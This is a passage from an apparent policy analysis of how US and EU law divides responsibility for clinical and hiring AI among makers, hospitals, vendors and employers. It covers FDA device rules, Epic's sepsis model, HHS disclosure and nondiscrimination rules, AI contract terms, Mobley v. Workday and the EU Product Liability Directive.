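| Testing before sale | The maker gathers evidence for the intended use | Nobody; the maker chose other sites |
| Clearance | The FDA reviews the evidence and the labelling | Nobody |
| Installation | None on the hospital to test accuracy | Nobody |
| Daily use | None on the radiologist, who answers to state law | Nobody, though the radiologist still reads each scan |
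| Software update | The maker follows its approved plan or files again | Usually nobody, because the maker can use its own test data |
| New scanner or different patients | None, unless the maker's labelling rules them out | Nobody |
| Death or serious injury | The hospital and the maker report it | Nobody, unless somebody suspects the software |

The maker's results may mean something quite different at the new hospital. Software with 90% sensitivity and specificity produces 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 scans in an emergency department where 10% of scans show a bleed. In an outpatient clinic where 2% do, it produces 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so radiologists there may learn to ignore it. Sensitivity and specificity could also fall, for example if the hospital's scanner produces grainier images than those in the test.

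The incident rules are unlikely to detect a drop in the software's sensitivity from 90% to 75%. When the software misses a bleed, the scan stays in its normal place in the queue, and the radiologist might find the bleed an hour later. If the patient dies, the hospital has to report the death only if it has reason to think the software contributed. Reports of single events reveal a broken part much more readily than a rise in missed bleeds.

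A hospital could measure the drop on its own. To estimate sensitivity to within about five percentage points, it would need roughly 140 bleeds, which means 1,400 scans if 10% show one and 7,000 if 2% do. A site that does 20 scans a day would take nearly a year to collect 7,000. The maker could collect enough scans much faster by pooling results from all its customers, but it is required to study performance after sale for only some devices.

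In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. That month the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued voluntary guidance advising hospitals to validate AI tools locally and monitor them.

### Software that a clinician can check

Some software escapes device law altogether. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

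- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that its maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

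The CT software does not qualify for the exemption because it analyses images. A program that warns of a drug interaction and shows the doctor the guideline behind the warning probably would. If it does, its vendor needs no clearance and files no adverse-event reports, and the law relies on the doctor to catch the program's errors.

The exclusion makes sense if the doctor has the time and knowledge to check the software's recommendations. It also gives vendors a more direct reason to explain those recommendations than the rest of device law does. But it assumes that doctors who can see the reasons will spot the bad ones. Jabbour and colleagues tested a similar assumption in a 2023 experiment in *JAMA*, a medical journal. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With advice from a deliberately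 biased model, their accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower. When the advice came with highlights showing which parts of the image the model had used, accuracy was about 9 points lower than without help, and the difference between the two drops could easily be chance. Software that analyses X-rays could not use the exclusion, and a written argument with references may be easier to check than a highlighted image, but the result is still a reason for caution about treating an explanation as a safeguard.

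Generative AI makes the condition harder to apply. A language model can supply fluent reasons and references for almost any recommendation. A doctor can check whether the references support the recommendation, but not whether the stated reasons led the model to it.

#### The 2026 guidance

In its first final guidance on the four conditions, in 2022, the FDA interpreted them narrowly. It treated software that gave a score for a specific disease as a device, and its examples of devices included software that detects sepsis and alerts staff. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute.

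The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that recommended a single diagnosis or treatment as a device because it did not offer the doctor a list of options. The new version eases enforcement against some of this software, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), by two food and drug lawyers, points out that the FDA did not seek public comment before issuing the change, which is unusual for a revision of this size. It also notes that the new guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

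Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, which is fair as a description of the law, since Congress has not changed the four conditions. Software may still be a device where the FDA merely declines to enforce, and a later commissioner could resume enforcement. But the change could matter a good deal to a vendor deciding whether to pay for a clinical study this year.

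### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that the FDA had never reviewed. The model scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of a hospital prediction tool in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It was an external validation, which means they tested Epic's model on patients whose data had not been used to build it.

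They studied 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The hospital sent an alert when a patient scored 6 or more, a threshold within the range Epic recommended. At that setting:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert (sensitivity) | 843 of 2,552 (33%) |
| Alerts that were for sepsis | 12% |
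| Sepsis cases that the model flagged and that had not received timely antibiotics | 183 (7%) |

The researchers also found that the model had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic's own documents had reported 76% to 83%.

Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. The study also covered one hospital, and doctors disagree about how to define sepsis. Later work supports part of each side's case. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues tested the model at nine hospitals in a single network and found that the same measure ranged from 55% to 73%, which suggests that the Michigan result was not an outlier and that one test cannot show how the model performs at every hospital. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined about 77,000 stays. The model ranked patients correctly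 87% of the time using predictions from the whole stay, but only 53% of the time using predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. It had apparently been picking up on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Results were more favourable at a hospital in Cleveland, where Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to care with or without alerts from Epic's model. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Both the doctors and a pharmacist received the alerts, so the staffing may have mattered as much as the model.

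Epic released a revised model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before use. In April 2024 the FDA authorised another company's sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, through De Novo review. Hospitals can therefore buy sepsis scores that have passed FDA review and others that have not. Nobody required Michigan to test the Epic model it was using.

### The duty on hospitals to look for discrimination

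Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every hospital and most doctors. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on patient care decision support tools. The rule covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including FDA-cleared software, software outside device law, and paper checklists.

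Since May 2025 hospitals and practices have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. HHS said it would consider an organisation's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, whether the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A small clinic that had asked its vendor about discrimination would therefore be in a much better position than a hospital chain that had not.

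The focus on inputs is too wide because many clinical models use age or sex, often for good medical reasons. It is also too narrow, since a tool can discriminate without using any of the listed characteristics. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Science* in 2019 with a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race, but it predicted future health costs as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The general ban on discrimination covers such a tool, but the duty to search for risky inputs would not lead a hospital to it.

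Physicians' groups fought the rule. According to its own summary of AI policy, the American Medical Association opposed the 2022 draft's "sweeping liability proposal", and the final text asks doctors for "reasonable efforts". Doctors had reason to object, since they could be held responsible for a model whose workings the vendor kept secret. HHS responded by adjusting the standard to what a user could be expected to know, but left the duty on the user.

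A federal court in Tennessee struck down the gender-identity provisions of the 2024 regulation in October 2025. The other provisions still apply, according to the HHS notice on the ruling, and HHS (2026) announced in June that the rule's core protections remained in effect. HHS's civil rights office enforces the rule but depends heavily on complaints, and patients who never learn that a score influenced their care are unlikely to complain.

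### The duty on vendors to disclose

The other rule came from a different part of HHS, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. From January 2025 a vendor whose certified product included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 facts about it. These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, the data it learned from, its validation and its known risks (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Vendors also had to apply risk management to these tools.

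ONC designed the two rules to fit together. Its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told doctors that the disclosures could help them comply with the Section 1557 rule. That rule required hospitals to look for discrimination, and vendors had to give them facts that would help. The disclosure rule covered only tools that the vendor supplied with its certified software. But as The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains, critics considered it the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI inside certified records, which support more than 96% of American hospitals.

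ONC proposed dropping the AI disclosure and risk management requirements in December 2025, in a rule known as HTI-5. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version, published on 26 October 2026, cuts 14 of the programme's 60 requirements and revises seven others. ONC removed fewer requirements than the 34 it had originally proposed, but it still dropped the AI disclosures and risk management. HHS estimates that the whole rule, which covers far more than AI, will save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

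According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, the compliance burden discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The first reason may be right, but it is weak support for the repeal, because the people who can use the disclosures are the committee that decides whether to buy the tool and the staff who check it later, as some commenters told ONC. FDA oversight doesn't cover software outside device law. The nondiscrimination rule binds the hospital, which has just lost a source of information for complying with it.

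#### Who wanted the disclosures

Most of the public comments on the disclosures opposed removing them. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that the Medical Group Management Association, which represents the managers of doctors' practices, warned that the change could "expose practices to greater direct evaluation and liability burden". In *ASTP/ONC HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), AMIA, which represents the medical informatics profession, supported the rule's aims but cautioned against removing the AI transparency criteria. The trial lawyers' association, AAJ (2026), argued that the criteria protected patients from errors in AI-assisted care. Its members also bring malpractice suits, in which the disclosures would be useful.

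The vendors were more satisfied. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health records software, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. This is evidence that it approved of the rule as a whole, but its statement does not single out the AI disclosures.

The American Hospital Association, hospitals' main association, had other priorities. It asked ONC to move more slowly to new data standards and to keep the privacy and security criteria. In a separate letter that month, it urged HHS to align AI policy with existing rules and avoid standalone ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*. A hospital that wants fewer federal rules for itself would find it awkward to demand more for its supplier. The association's largest members can also get information from vendors by negotiating,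 which the practices that spoke up for the disclosures generally cannot do.

This is close to what Wilson called client politics. The saving goes to a small number of software companies, while the burden is spread over thousands of hospitals and practices and their patients. Each would have to ask for information that vendors previously had to supply to everyone.

### How many hospitals test their tools

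In 2023, the American Hospital Association asked US hospitals whether they tested the predictive models they used. Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias.

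ONC's own analysis of the following year's survey, published in 2025, gave higher figures. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their records systems. Of those hospitals, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% after it had gone into use. By those figures, nearly one American hospital in five used predictive AI without checking it for bias.

The hospitals reported on themselves, and nobody verified their answers. "Evaluated" could mean a proper local validation or a brief look at the vendor's slides. Still, the numbers are too high to support the claim that hospitals never check unless a law makes them. The 2024 figures predate the May 2025 deadline for the Section 1557 rule, but HHS had already published the rule and some hospitals were probably preparing for it.

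In ONC's 2024 figures, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, against 37% of independent ones. Nong and colleagues found that system members, hospitals with high operating margins and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to have tested locally. Testing takes data and statisticians, and small rural hospitals are short of both. A duty to test every tool would therefore change little at Michigan but be expensive for the small hospitals that most need the results. The disclosures were a cheap partial substitute for local testing, because the vendor produced them once for all its customers.

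A buyer with staff and legal power can learn much more. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, which runs in six states, AI vendors help to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic, show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors in the first three months. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The increase is not an error rate, since the AI's job was partly to pass uncertain cases to people, but anyone investigating how often the AI was wrong would need both figures.

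### Europe's device rules and the AI Act

European device law also starts with the manufacturer, but it covers more software than American law does. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a program which checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. EU law has no general exclusion for software whose advice a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government designates to check products. The manufacturer must also collect data on how the device performs throughout its life, which does more than American law to close the gap in the CT example. The regulation mostly leaves hospitals' duties to national governments.

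Hospitals that make and use their own devices, including software, do not need a notified body or a CE mark if they work under a suitable quality system, document the design, publish a declaration, review their experience with the device, and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. The software must still meet the general safety requirements, and the hospital cannot transfer it to another legal entity. A university hospital with data scientists can therefore fit a sepsis model to its own patients, but cannot give it to a smaller hospital that is a separate legal entity.

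The AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products will also apply from August 2028. AI in a device that a notified body must assess will count as high-risk, and a hospital that uses it will be a deployer with the general duties in Article 26, such as monitoring and human oversight. Software that a hospital makes for itself will probably not count as high-risk, because the category covers only devices that a notified body must assess.

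Patients gain less than job applicants. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved, the right to an explanation and the fundamental-rights assessment apply only to the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage systems but not ordinary diagnostic devices, so a patient could be entitled to an explanation when software gives them low priority for emergency care, but not when it misreads their scan.

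*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act regulates providers and deployers but contains little about what clinicians need in order to use a prediction well. The paper examines a tool that helps intensive-care coordinators decide which patients can move to another ward by predicting how long each patient will stay. Two of the five researchers work for the company developing the tool, and the team has a professional interest in methods for explaining AI, but their reading of the Act is sound.

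#### The attempt to take devices out

Device makers objected to having to comply with both the AI Act and the device regulations. MedTech Europe, their trade association, wanted devices moved to the part of the AI Act's product list where the high-risk rules do not apply directly and the sector's own law governs. The European Commission proposed this in December 2025 as part of a revision of the device regulations. The same proposal would loosen the conditions for in-house devices.

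The manufacturers' argument about duplication was reasonable. Device law already requires risk management, technical files, outside assessment and monitoring after sale, and notified bodies were short of capacity even before they were asked to assess AI. The Commission could remove most of the duplication by accepting one set of documents for both laws.

Moving devices off the main list would also remove the hospital's duties under Article 26, which have no equivalent in European device law. Manufacturers' lobbying would then have exempted hospitals, which had less need to lobby for the change themselves. The AI Act amendments of July 2026 moved machinery off the list but left medical devices on it. Until the device proposal is settled, a hospital cannot tell whether it will have to monitor its diagnostic AI under the AI Act or only under national rules.

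### A model with no single intended use

Device law requires a company to commit to a use for its product and then prove that the product is fit for that use. The maker of a general-purpose model can decline to commit to one. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT that can draw on a user's medical records, but it says the section is not for diagnosis or treatment. American rules let the FDA infer a product's intended use from its design and how the company sells it, as well as from the company's claims. But the FDA cannot find a new intended use solely because the company knows that doctors use the product in other ways.

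A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a general chatbot and asks for a diagnosis is practising medicine with an ordinary office tool. The model's maker probably has no duty to the FDA. The hospital may have a duty to the patient, since the Section 1557 rule covers any technology it uses to support clinical decisions, but it has little chance of learning how the model uses age or ethnicity. Colorado's law has much the same result for an employer that scores CVs with a chatbot whose terms forbid that use. In both cases, a disclaimer moves the duty from the maker to the organisation using the model, which knows less about it.

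By contrast, a company that builds a diagnostic product on the same model has claimed a medical use, so it is a manufacturer and must provide the evidence, even though it depends on an AI laboratory that can alter or withdraw the model. The company can use a fixed version for as long as the laboratory offers one, and include later versions in the change plan it agrees with the FDA. It will struggle to investigate errors caused by the model's training, which it cannot see.

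Reviewing the general model for every medical use would be slow. If a laboratory sought clearance for 50 uses and needed 400 labelled cases for each, it would need 20,000 cases. It would also have to test again after each significant update, and doctors would keep finding new uses. The FDA has not settled on an alternative. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" of generative AI and asked for feedback, as Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*.

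Device law's requirement of evidence before sale transfers well to companies that sell a specific product, even if they built it on somebody else's model, but badly to the laboratory that built the model, because it would have to predict what its customers will do. Two smaller parts of device law suit laboratories better, because neither requires them to know every use in advance. Laboratories could give notice before a model changes, so that product makers and hospitals can test again, and they could be required to collect and investigate reports of serious harm from the companies that build on their models. A hospital would still need to check how the product performs on its own patients, which American device law has never required.

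## How contracts and courts move responsibility between developers and deployers

Even when a statute divides duties between developers and deployers, their contract can shift the cost from one to the other, and a court may later hold liable a company that thought the law did not cover it. Contracts mostly place responsibility on the deployer, although large customers have forced developers to take some of it back. In the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, the job applicants are trying to hold the vendor liable.

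### What standard terms do

| Term | Usual content | Effect on the employer in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | The vendor owes at most what the customer paid it over the past year | The employer recovers little after a large award |
| Disclaimer | The vendor supplies the tool "as is" and does not promise correct results | The employer has no easy contract claim when the scores are wrong |
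| Usage policy | A list of forbidden uses, with conditions on others | A breach can cost the employer its access to the tool |
| Indemnity | One company pays the other's losses from certain claims | It often covers copyright but seldom discrimination |
| Audit right | The customer may inspect the vendor's records or systems | Without it, the employer relies on what the vendor chooses to report |

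Suppose an employer pays the vendor $10,000 a year, and a group of rejected female applicants wins $1 million from the employer. If the vendor's tool was 70% to blame, dividing the damages by fault would charge the vendor $700,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the employer recovers only $10,000 and bears the other $990,000.

American discrimination law gives the employer little help in shifting liability beyond what its contract provides. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, has no right to make another party contribute to what it owes. Even an indemnity in the contract may fail. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let the apartment company Archstone recover from its architect the cost of fixing buildings that broke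 disability law, because that would have let Archstone hand off a duty that Congress had placed on it. Other courts may decide differently for software.

The vendor in turn has a contract with the laboratory. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered business customers in 2025 capped their liability at about what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both promised to defend customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but not against discrimination claims. Customers had to cover the laboratory's losses from claims over their own inputs or their breaches of the usage policy, and OpenAI's customers also had to cover claims over applications they had built. A recruitment vendor that built its tool on an OpenAI model would therefore have had to cover OpenAI's losses from claims by rejected applicants, while OpenAI owed the vendor no similar protection.

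Developers' promises to protect customers from copyright claims show that they will accept a risk when enough customers demand it. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all announced these promises between September and November 2023, when corporate buyers were worried about lawsuits over training data. A developer can also defend a copyright claim once for all its customers, whereas a discrimination claim depends on what each employer did.

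A developer's usage policy can affect its legal responsibility, because both Colorado's law and the EU AI Act make that responsibility depend partly on the uses the developer documents or permits. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as employment, housing and credit without human review. If an employer uses a vendor's OpenAI-based software to screen CVs and has nobody read them, it may put the vendor in breach of the vendor's contract with OpenAI. Anthropic's 2025 policy required human review and disclosure in similar fields, but only for consumer-facing products, so it may not have covered software that scores CVs for a recruiter.

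There is little evidence on how common such terms are. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, reported in 2025 that 88% of the AI vendors in its database capped their own liability, while 38% capped the customer's. TermScout sells its ratings, and its database may not represent the market, but the imbalance is consistent with the published terms. A contract can also require the employer to indemnify the vendor, though Colorado will void an indemnity that covers the vendor's own discrimination (Cozen O'Connor, *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*, 2026).

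### Customers that can change the terms

Suppose a school district pays $8,000 a year for tutoring software and asks the vendor to raise its liability cap. If the vendor's lawyer spends ten hours on the request at $400 an hour, the work costs half the year's revenue from the contract. So the vendor will offer its standard terms, and the district will probably sign them.

Larger districts can negotiate contract terms, but those terms protect them only if the vendor can meet its obligations. Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, agreed in 2023 to pay up to $6 million for a chatbot from a start-up called AllHere. The district had paid about $3 million by June 2024, when AllHere put most of its staff on leave. The company soon went bankrupt.

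Small buyers gain some power by acting together. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, an alliance of American schools and vendors, publishes a standard privacy agreement that lets a vendor extend the terms it has given one district to others in the same state. The agreement covers pupils' data but does little about wrong scores or biased results.

The Dutch government has had much more success. European data protection law requires the organisation that decides how to use personal data (the "controller") to assess risky uses in advance and to use only suppliers that offer sufficient safeguards. These duties fall on the customer even when the supplier causes the problem. In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry commissioned an assessment of Microsoft Office, which ran on about 300,000 government computers. The assessors found eight high risks, mostly because Microsoft was collecting detailed data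 on officials' use of the software and had not clearly told them.

The Dutch government could have stopped using Office, and Microsoft had good reason to believe that a regulator might eventually force it to. In 2019 Microsoft agreed to handle the data only on the government's behalf and for a short list of purposes, gave the government audit rights and changed the software. That November Microsoft extended similar terms to its business customers worldwide, so small employers that had never negotiated benefited from a duty on a Dutch ministry.

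Google went through much the same process. A Dutch assessment of its Workspace office software found high risks, and the national privacy regulator warned schools about using it. In July 2021 Google agreed with the schools' and universities' purchasing organisations to limit its use of their data. A Dutch school alone had little more power than an American district, but the schools could threaten to leave together.

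The Dutch have since applied the method to generative AI. In December 2024 SURF, the universities' IT cooperative, advised its members not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, after an assessment found four high risks. By September 2025 Microsoft had made enough changes for SURF to advise caution instead, though two medium risks remained. One was that Copilot could generate inaccurate personal data.

In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the law. The Commission had not specified clearly enough what data Microsoft could collect or why, and had not properly protected data sent outside Europe. The EDPS gave the Commission until 9 December 2024 to suspend the unlawful transfers and make its use of the software comply with the law. It gave no orders to Microsoft,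 which was only the supplier.

The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, so the customer fought the regulator alongside the company whose terms had led to the decision. They also renegotiated the contract. Microsoft accepted the Commission's tighter terms, which specified the purposes of processing and limited data transfers, and the EDPS closed the case in July 2025.

These precedents give limited support for placing duties on large deployers. Technicians could record the data that Office sent to Microsoft, but an employer may need thousands of applicants to detect a biased score. Microsoft's customers also had a specific legal reason to reject bad terms. The EU AI Act requires a vendor to make written agreements with its suppliers, but does not require an employer to obtain any particular terms from the vendor.

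Customers that can renegotiate their contracts with developers have less reason to fight a law that binds them. They also have less reason to ask for duties on developers, as is the case for the largest American hospitals.

### Suing the vendor: *Mobley v. Workday*

Federal law against job discrimination binds employers, and Workday says it is only a software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Derek Mobley argues that the law covers Workday anyway, because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that theory and let the case proceed. She held that a company can be liable as an agent when employers delegate to it a task they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program performs the task.

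Lin illustrated the limit of this liability with the example of an employer who sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product did not help choose whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools, by contrast, recommended some applicants and rejected others.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers that use it. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew. Lin concluded that, without agency liability, it appeared nobody would be liable.

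Mobley lost several other claims. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. His California-law claim that Workday had helped employers discriminate failed because he had not identified any employer that had done so. His main surviving claims were for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

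In the hiring example, the vendor might argue that the employer made the decision when it set the threshold at 70. The ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) weakens that defence. Workday had said that its software could not reject anyone without the employer's involvement. Judge Lin answered that taking part in the decision was enough, and that an applicant whose skills the software rated a "low" match could count as someone it had declined to recommend. She gave preliminary approval to a group claim by applicants aged 40 and over. The standard at that stage is low because approval mainly lets the plaintiffs notify others who might join.

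Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) backed Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance that it later deleted. The agency has since stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints, which leaves private plaintiffs to test the theory in suits like this one.

In June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's discrimination law. She held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so Workday's liability does not depend on whether its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Colorado's new law ties the developer's liability much more closely to how the deployer used the tool.

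Workday has won some disputes over evidence. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so a vendor that tests through its lawyers may be able to withhold the results from the people it rejected. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age-discrimination question early, so no appeals court has reviewed her rulings yet.

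On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. It argues that its more than 11,500 customers each turn on and configure the features themselves, so a court would have to examine the question of agency job by job. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

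Employers that had not enabled the features are a useful, if rough, control group. But most applications fail everywhere, so statements from people who were nearly always rejected could not reveal a difference of a few percentage points. The plaintiffs have a harder problem with age, which Workday says their expert did not analyse because the data they obtained does not record it. Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027.

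Under the theory, applicants can sue the vendor as well as the employer. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that, according to employment lawyers, employers are still responsible for bias in tools they buy. Court filings state that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software, so a vendor could face very large damages even if each applicant recovered little.

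That prospect changes what vendors want from legislators. A vendor usually does best with no new statute while it believes existing law does not cover it, but once a judge treats it as an agent, a statute that limits each company's responsibility to its own role becomes more attractive. Workday told the court that any gap in the law was for legislators to fill, while Lin thought Congress had filled it by including agents. Employers gain a co-defendant with money, so they have less reason to oppose laws on hiring software. But vendors may respond by raising prices or demanding indemnities.

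### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, gives injured people a claim that no contract between companies can limit. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

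The directive treats software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Manufacturers are responsible for defects that arise after the sale while they still control the software. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that they can be liable for faulty updates or for failing to supply security updates, and that the old €500 deduction from property claims disappears. The rules don't cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a product is responsible for the result.

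Suppose a company builds a laboratory's model into the CT software from the hospital example, and a defect in the model causes the software to miss a bleed. The patient can sue the software company as manufacturer and the laboratory as the maker of a defective component. Each is liable for the full damages, and they settle their shares between themselves. The laboratory can avoid liability if the fault lay in the software company's design or in its instructions to the laboratory. A small firm that supplies a software component can agree with the manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek a share of the damages from it. The hospital is not liable under the directive unless it substantially modified the software, though it may still be liable for negligence.

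The rules on who can claim exclude most of the people affected by consequential decisions.

| Person harmed | Loss | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Patient whose bleed the software missed | Physical injury | Yes |
| User who develops a medically recognised psychological illness because of a defective chatbot | Injury to mental health | Yes |
| Parent whose family photographs a faulty update destroys | Private data | Yes |
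| Applicant whom a biased tool rejected | Discrimination and lost pay | No |
| Borrower whom a faulty credit score cost a loan | Money alone | No |
| Hospital that had to repeat scans | Business loss | No |

Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the directive, and neither can customers who lose only money, so contracts still govern those losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves clients to bear losses from its AI agent, and notes that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money.

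Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Januschewsky reported five days before the deadline that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so Austrians may have to rely on older rules until parliament acts.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped the rejected applicant. The Commission wrote it for claims that depend on fault, and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. The directive would have let people harmed by high-risk systems ask a court to order disclosure of evidence, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

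The withdrawal has reopened the argument about who should be responsible for AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The Act does little for the applicant, however, because it provides for fines and complaints to regulators but gives no right to damages. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, also discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

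Hospitals have little reason to oppose strict product liability, because it falls on their suppliers. It doesn't lower costs for employers and banks, so it gives their associations no reason to soften their opposition to a law on hiring or credit.

### A duty developers could not pass down

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) proposes making liability the main way to regulate AI. It divides cases by whether a company deploys a system once or keeps updating it, and by the source of the problem with its data. The problem may arise independently of the companies and users, as when the world changes and old data becomes outdated, or from people's behaviour, as when users try to trick the system.

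| Source of the data problem | System deployed once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Behaviour of users or companies | Deployer liable | Developer and deployer jointly liable |

Their example of a system deployed once is a number plate reader in a car park. The developer should update the software if the country changes its plate design, but the car park is responsible for dealing with fake plates. If a chatbot keeps learning from its users, both the developer and the deployer should guard against people who feed it false data.

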